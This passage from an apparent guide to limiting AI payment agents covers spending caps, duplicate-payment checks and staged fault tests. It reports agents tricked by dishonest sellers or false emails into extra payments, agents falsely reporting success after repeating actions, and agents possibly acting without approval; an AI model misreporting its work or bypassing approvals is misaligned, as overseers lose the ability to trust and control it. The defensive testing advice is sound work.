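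Suppose the manager's phone shows a request to raise the office agent's cap from $50 to $500 a day. The reason on the screen may come from the agent, which may have got it from a false email. The payment service should therefore add facts from its own records, such as the current cap, what the agent has spent today and who the blocked payment was for. If that payment would have bought ten gift cards, the manager will probably want to phone whoever asked for them. Stablecoin Insider advises against raising a wallet's limit "if only the agent is asking."

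A prepaid wallet's balance can serve as a last limit. If the wallet holds $300 and can't borrow or refill itself, the agent can't spend more than $300 from it, even if every cap fails. But the manager has to top it up by hand, and the agent may run out of money on a busy day. She could keep two days' normal spending in the wallet and have it message her when half is gone.

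## Testing the limits and finding what they miss

A cap can work as designed, on a system the agent can't alter, and still allow losses that stay below it. Whoever sets the cap can find some of these gaps with simple arithmetic, but others show up only in testing.

### Small payments and card testing

The simplest gap appears when a firm's software checks each payment but not the total. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), an agent may spend up to $100 at a time, and the company's policy allows $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

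The payment industry deals with split purchases by capping total spending, which works just as well for agents. The cap applies whether or not anyone recognises that the agent has split a purchase. Srivastava and Paul's detectors had to recognise the splitting, and they flagged only 53% of the simulated sessions in which an agent split its spending to stay under a limit.

A cap on total spending does little to stop card testing, in which a thief makes one or two very small payments to find out whether a stolen card works (Visa, 2025). A $1 payment hardly changes the total, and the real theft comes later. A single shop may receive only one payment from each card, so the pattern is clearest to someone who can compare payments across many shops.

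Visa does this across its whole network. Visa (2024) put the fraud losses from such attacks, which also include guessing card details, at $1.1 billion a year. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), Visa blocked 13% more of these attacks over a recent six-month period, and the losses were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. Visa sells fraud protection, and the report doesn't include the number of genuine payments Visa stopped.

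Visa's monitoring covers an agent's card automatically, though an agent that makes many small, fast purchases may be mistaken for a card tester. The monitoring doesn't cover a cryptocurrency wallet or an email account. If a principal finds an unexplained $1 charge, she should replace the card, even if the agent's spending is far below its cap. If she misses the charge, the cap still limits how much the thief can take afterwards.

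### Spending spread over many agents

If a firm gives 50 agents $100 a day each, it has set a limit of

50 × $100 = $5,000 a day

whether or not anyone chose that figure. A fault that affects all the agents could cost the firm $5,000 in a day without any agent breaking its own cap.

More careful checking by each agent wouldn't help when agents don't know what the others are spending. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share an unspent budget of 10. Each correctly finds that spending 6 is within the budget, but together they spend 12.

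The paper's two solutions are to have a shared ledger check the total before each payment goes through, or to give each agent a fixed share of the budget. With fixed shares, one agent can't use what another hasn't spent, as with the budget split across five cards. A shared ledger avoids this problem and takes very little computing time. In a test by Mohammadi, reserving and confirming an amount typically took 2.6 millionths of a second, though that excludes the time needed to save the total permanently or coordinate several computers.

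Wise's *Spend Limits* describes shared counters that limit spending across all of a cardholder's cards, and Stripe offers them too. They suit agents well as long as all the cards come from one company. Otherwise, the firm needs to keep its own total or give each provider a fixed share of the limit.

The counter should also persist across restarts. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a retry may recreate an agent under a new identity. If the cap is tied to that identity, the agent gets a new allowance each time it restarts.

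Agents shouldn't work out the remaining budget themselves. One task in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, involved paying suppliers from a $40,000 credit facility. The firm had already borrowed $11,313.78 and committed another $21,000, which left $7,686.22. The agent paid out too much in all 32 attempts. In 31 of them it instructed payments of $19,000, which is the amount left if you subtract the commitments but not the money already borrowed.

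An agent can also spread its spending over many payees. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged none of the 27 sessions in which the agent kept changing whom it paid. A shared total still counts those payments, and a list of approved payees would stop most of them.

### Slow leakage

Suppose an agent has a cap of $200 a day and normally spends $120. A fault then adds $40 a day of purchases nobody needs. The agent spends $160 a day, never reaches the cap, and wastes $14,600 in a year.

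The usual answer is a second cap over a longer period. The firm could add a rolling cap of $4,000 in any 30 days, slightly above the normal $3,600. The fault would use up the $400 of spare room in ten days, and the agent would stop. But a fault that wasted $10 a day would bring the 30-day total to only $3,900, so it could continue indefinitely. The largest daily leak that a longer cap will never catch is

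(cap − normal spending) / days in the window

which here is $400/30, or about $13 a day. Longer caps are worth having for agents, but making them tight enough to catch every small leak would also block legitimate purchases in any busy month.

Some criminals have allegedly made large sums from many small charges. According to Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, police arrested 18 people suspected of charging cards for fake online subscriptions between 2016 and 2021. The suspects allegedly kept each monthly payment below €50 so that victims wouldn't become suspicious, and gave the payments obscure descriptions. The fraud came to at least €300 million. SecurityWeek reports Europol's count of more than 4.3 million victims, or roughly €70 each. Almost no cardholder would accept a spending cap low enough to prevent losses that small.

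Somebody has to check what the payments were for, which is easier with an agent than with a family's credit card because the firm can require an order on record for every payment. Once a month, the manager could get a list of payees with the year's total for each and the orders behind it. If a supplier charges $13 a month and nobody can find the order, she should cancel the payment. She shouldn't assume that a payment company will spot the problem first, since five executives from such companies were among those arrested in the Eurojust case.

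### Repeat charges

Payment companies have long checked for customers who pay twice by accident. *Velocity Controls and Filters*, documentation from the payment processor E-xact, describes a typical check, which denies a payment if an earlier one within a set time used the same gateway, transaction type, card number and amount.

This check works well for a shopper who clicks "pay" twice, but less well for agents. If two agents pay the same $412 invoice with different cards, the check misses the duplicate. It also misses a second payment made after the time limit. It would wrongly block a firm that had good reason to place two $40 orders within an hour.

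A duplicate-payment check for agents should compare what each payment is for. Srivastava and Paul give each intended purchase its own label, because paying twice for one item can otherwise look identical to buying two. Their check caught 410 of the 411 simulated sessions in which an agent paid twice with no fraudster involved.

#### The Agent Money Benchmark

Dishonest sellers can also ask an agent to pay again. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models the same 80 payment tasks. The agents had to buy data from simulated sellers with real digital currency, stay within a budget, and submit an answer and an expense report. The researchers then compared the payments with what the sellers had quoted and delivered.

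| Type of task | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 276 of 324 | 85.2% |
| Buying data within a budget | 304 of 324 | 93.8% |
| Dealing with dishonest sellers | 205 of 312 | 65.7% |

When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet had also passed every budget task, so a firm that tested only whether it kept to a budget would have thought it reliable.

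A value cap often misses duplicate payments because they fit within the budget. In one task the budget was $0.024, and both models had spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a sheet of company data. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001, bringing its total to $0.013. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. A cap of $0.015 would have stopped Opus, which passed the task, and allowed Sonnet's duplicate payment.

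A receipt check would have caught the duplicate. Before each payment, the software checks whether the firm has already paid for the same item on the same order, and refuses the payment if it has. The firm can still buy the same paper every week, because each purchase has a new order number. The order number should come from the firm's own records, because a deceived agent might supply a new one.

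Chen and colleagues also recommend comparing each quote with the seller's list price. Agents accepted 60 of the 343 quotes above that price. Repeat charges and high quotes together accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller's trap worked.

These results need some caution because the sums were tiny, and an agent might behave differently with $500 at stake. Each model also attempted each task only once. BlockRun, which developed the benchmark, operates the service used to run the models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The overall rates also average across very different models. Three of the 12 passed 79 tasks each without making a payment or budget error, so a firm should test the model it plans to use.

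#### Payments that may or may not have gone through

An honest agent can pay twice if it sends a payment and gets no answer. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks in which some requests failed this way. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. But when the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs.

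The standard remedy for duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that stays with a request through every retry so that the service carries out the request only once. When Li made keys available for every action, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

A key prevents a duplicate payment only if both requests produce the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. That helps when one agent retries within minutes. But if two agents receive the same invoice, or one agent receives it again the next month, the keys will differ and both payments will go through. For invoices, it's better to build the key from the supplier and the invoice number. If a supplier doesn't accept keys, the firm's own payment software can refuse a second request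 for the same invoice until it has confirmed the outcome of the first.

### A test in four steps

#### Step 1: Replay past activity

The firm first takes a few months of past payments and works out which ones the new limit would have stopped. Some card companies provide a tool for this, but Lithic's generally doesn't support velocity limits, according to its *Backtesting Authorization Rules*. The tool also tests each rule separately and leaves out payments that the network or merchant declined earlier.

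A firm can do the replay itself in a spreadsheet, as long as it processes the payments in order. Suppose the cap is $200 a day and the agent made payments of $150, $80 and $40. The cap would have declined the $80 payment, which would have brought the total to $230, and then allowed the $40 payment, for a total of $190. Someone who included the declined payment in the running total would count two declines instead of one.

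The replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to the decline. The agent might have waited, or retried the same payment 400 times.

#### Step 2: Run the limit without enforcing it

The next step is to run the draft rule in shadow mode, which records what it would have declined while an older or looser cap stays in force. Lithic's *Analytics and Observability* describes daily reports that compare a draft rule with the active one. In its example, the active rule declined 8 of 1,051 payments and the draft would have declined 21.

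Someone now has to find out whether the firm wanted the 13 extra payments. Lithic's reports currently give only totals, so the firm needs its own log of what the draft would have stopped. The reports also come out only once a day, which is too slow to catch a faulty agent.

#### Step 3: Cause some faults on purpose

Weeks of normal activity may never include a retry loop or a duplicate invoice. The firm should create these problems itself, using a simulated shop or a card with only $20 on it.

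| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Use an expired card and have the agent retry every second | The software blocks the retries and alerts the manager |
| Duplicate invoice | Send one invoice to two agents with different cards | The supplier gets one payment |
| Lost reply | Complete a payment but tell the agent that it timed out | The supplier gets one payment, and the total counts it once |
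| Late payment | Report a timeout, then complete the payment 90 seconds later | The supplier gets one payment |
| Simultaneous requests | Have three agents ask for the last $10 at the same moment | One request succeeds |
| Restart | Restart an agent that has spent half its allowance | The agent has only the other half left |
| Slow leak | Add a small monthly charge with no order behind it | The manager finds it in the monthly list |
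| Urgent bill | Request a genuine payment at 3 a.m. with the cap used up | The reserve or the second approver releases it |

The last test matters as much as the others because a limit that stops every fault could also block the payment that keeps the firm's website online.

Testers should check the results against the bank's or shop's records, because an agent's own report of success is weak evidence. In Li's experiment, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action.

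Tests for faults that depend on timing need many repetitions. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, ran three agents at once on a shared budget and repeated the test 30 times for each method of tracking the total spent. Even if all 30 runs stay within budget, the true failure rate could be as high as 10% by the 3/n rule. Since these tests are easy to automate, a firm could run 300, which would lower that upper bound to 1% if they all stayed within budget.

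#### Step 4: Enforce the limit and watch

The firm should enforce the new limit on one agent first and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules*, a new rule takes effect as soon as the business enables it, so it is better to enable one on a Tuesday morning than on a Friday evening.

For the first few weeks, the firm should compare the counter with its own list of payments. Lithic lets a business look up how much of a card's limit has been used. If the agent has spent $140 but the counter shows $90, the filter is probably leaving out some payments, or the agent has another way to pay.

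The firm should repeat the fault tests whenever it changes the agent, the payment software or the rule. Knight Capital skipped such a retest before its trading loss.

### Five measures to keep

| Measure | Bad reading | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss reached | Close to the most the cap allows | Nobody noticed the fault before the cap stopped it | Check more often, or send warnings earlier |
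| | Above the most the cap allows | Some payments aren't reaching the counter | Look for other cards, new agents and simultaneous requests |
| Share of legitimate work stopped | High, or rising | The cap is too low for the job, or the job has grown | Raise the cap for that job, if the firm can afford the larger loss |
| Time to release | Longer than the payment could wait | Nobody was available to approve it | Add a second approver or a small reserve |
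| Approvals per day | So many that the principal approves nearly all of them unread | The agent asks about routine payments | Clear regular payees in advance and group the rest into one list |
| Limits never reached | No stops for months | The cap is too loose, the counter is broken, or everything is fine | Test the limit with a deliberate fault |

The share of legitimate work stopped is the number of wanted payments that the limit blocked or delayed, divided by all the wanted payments the agent requested. If the agent requested 400 wanted payments in a month and the limit blocked or delayed 12, the share is 3%. The firm should also count jobs that the agent abandoned after a refusal, because otherwise the share could fall just because the agent had stopped requesting payments.

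The average time to release can hide the one delay that mattered. Suppose the manager released 11 of the 12 payments within ten minutes, but the other waited 60 hours over a weekend. The average is just over five hours, which isn't close to any of the actual waits. If the delayed payment was the web-hosting bill, the firm needs someone who can approve payments at weekends.

A low number of approvals isn't always good, since the agent may have found a way to act without asking. A high number is a problem mainly if the manager has stopped reading the requests. To check whether she still reads them, a colleague could occasionally add an obviously wrong request, such as $900 for a supplier that doesn't exist, with the payment disabled. If she approves it, the agent should send her fewer requests, with more information in each.

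A limit that the agent never reaches is hard to interpret, because everything may be working, or the limit may be too high or not enforced. The firm should first compare the cap with the agent's spending on its busiest day. If the agent spent $160 that day, a cap of $2,000 exposes the firm to a much larger loss for no benefit. The firm should then try a payment that would exceed the cap, using a shop that has agreed to refund it. If the payment goes through, the limit wasn't working.
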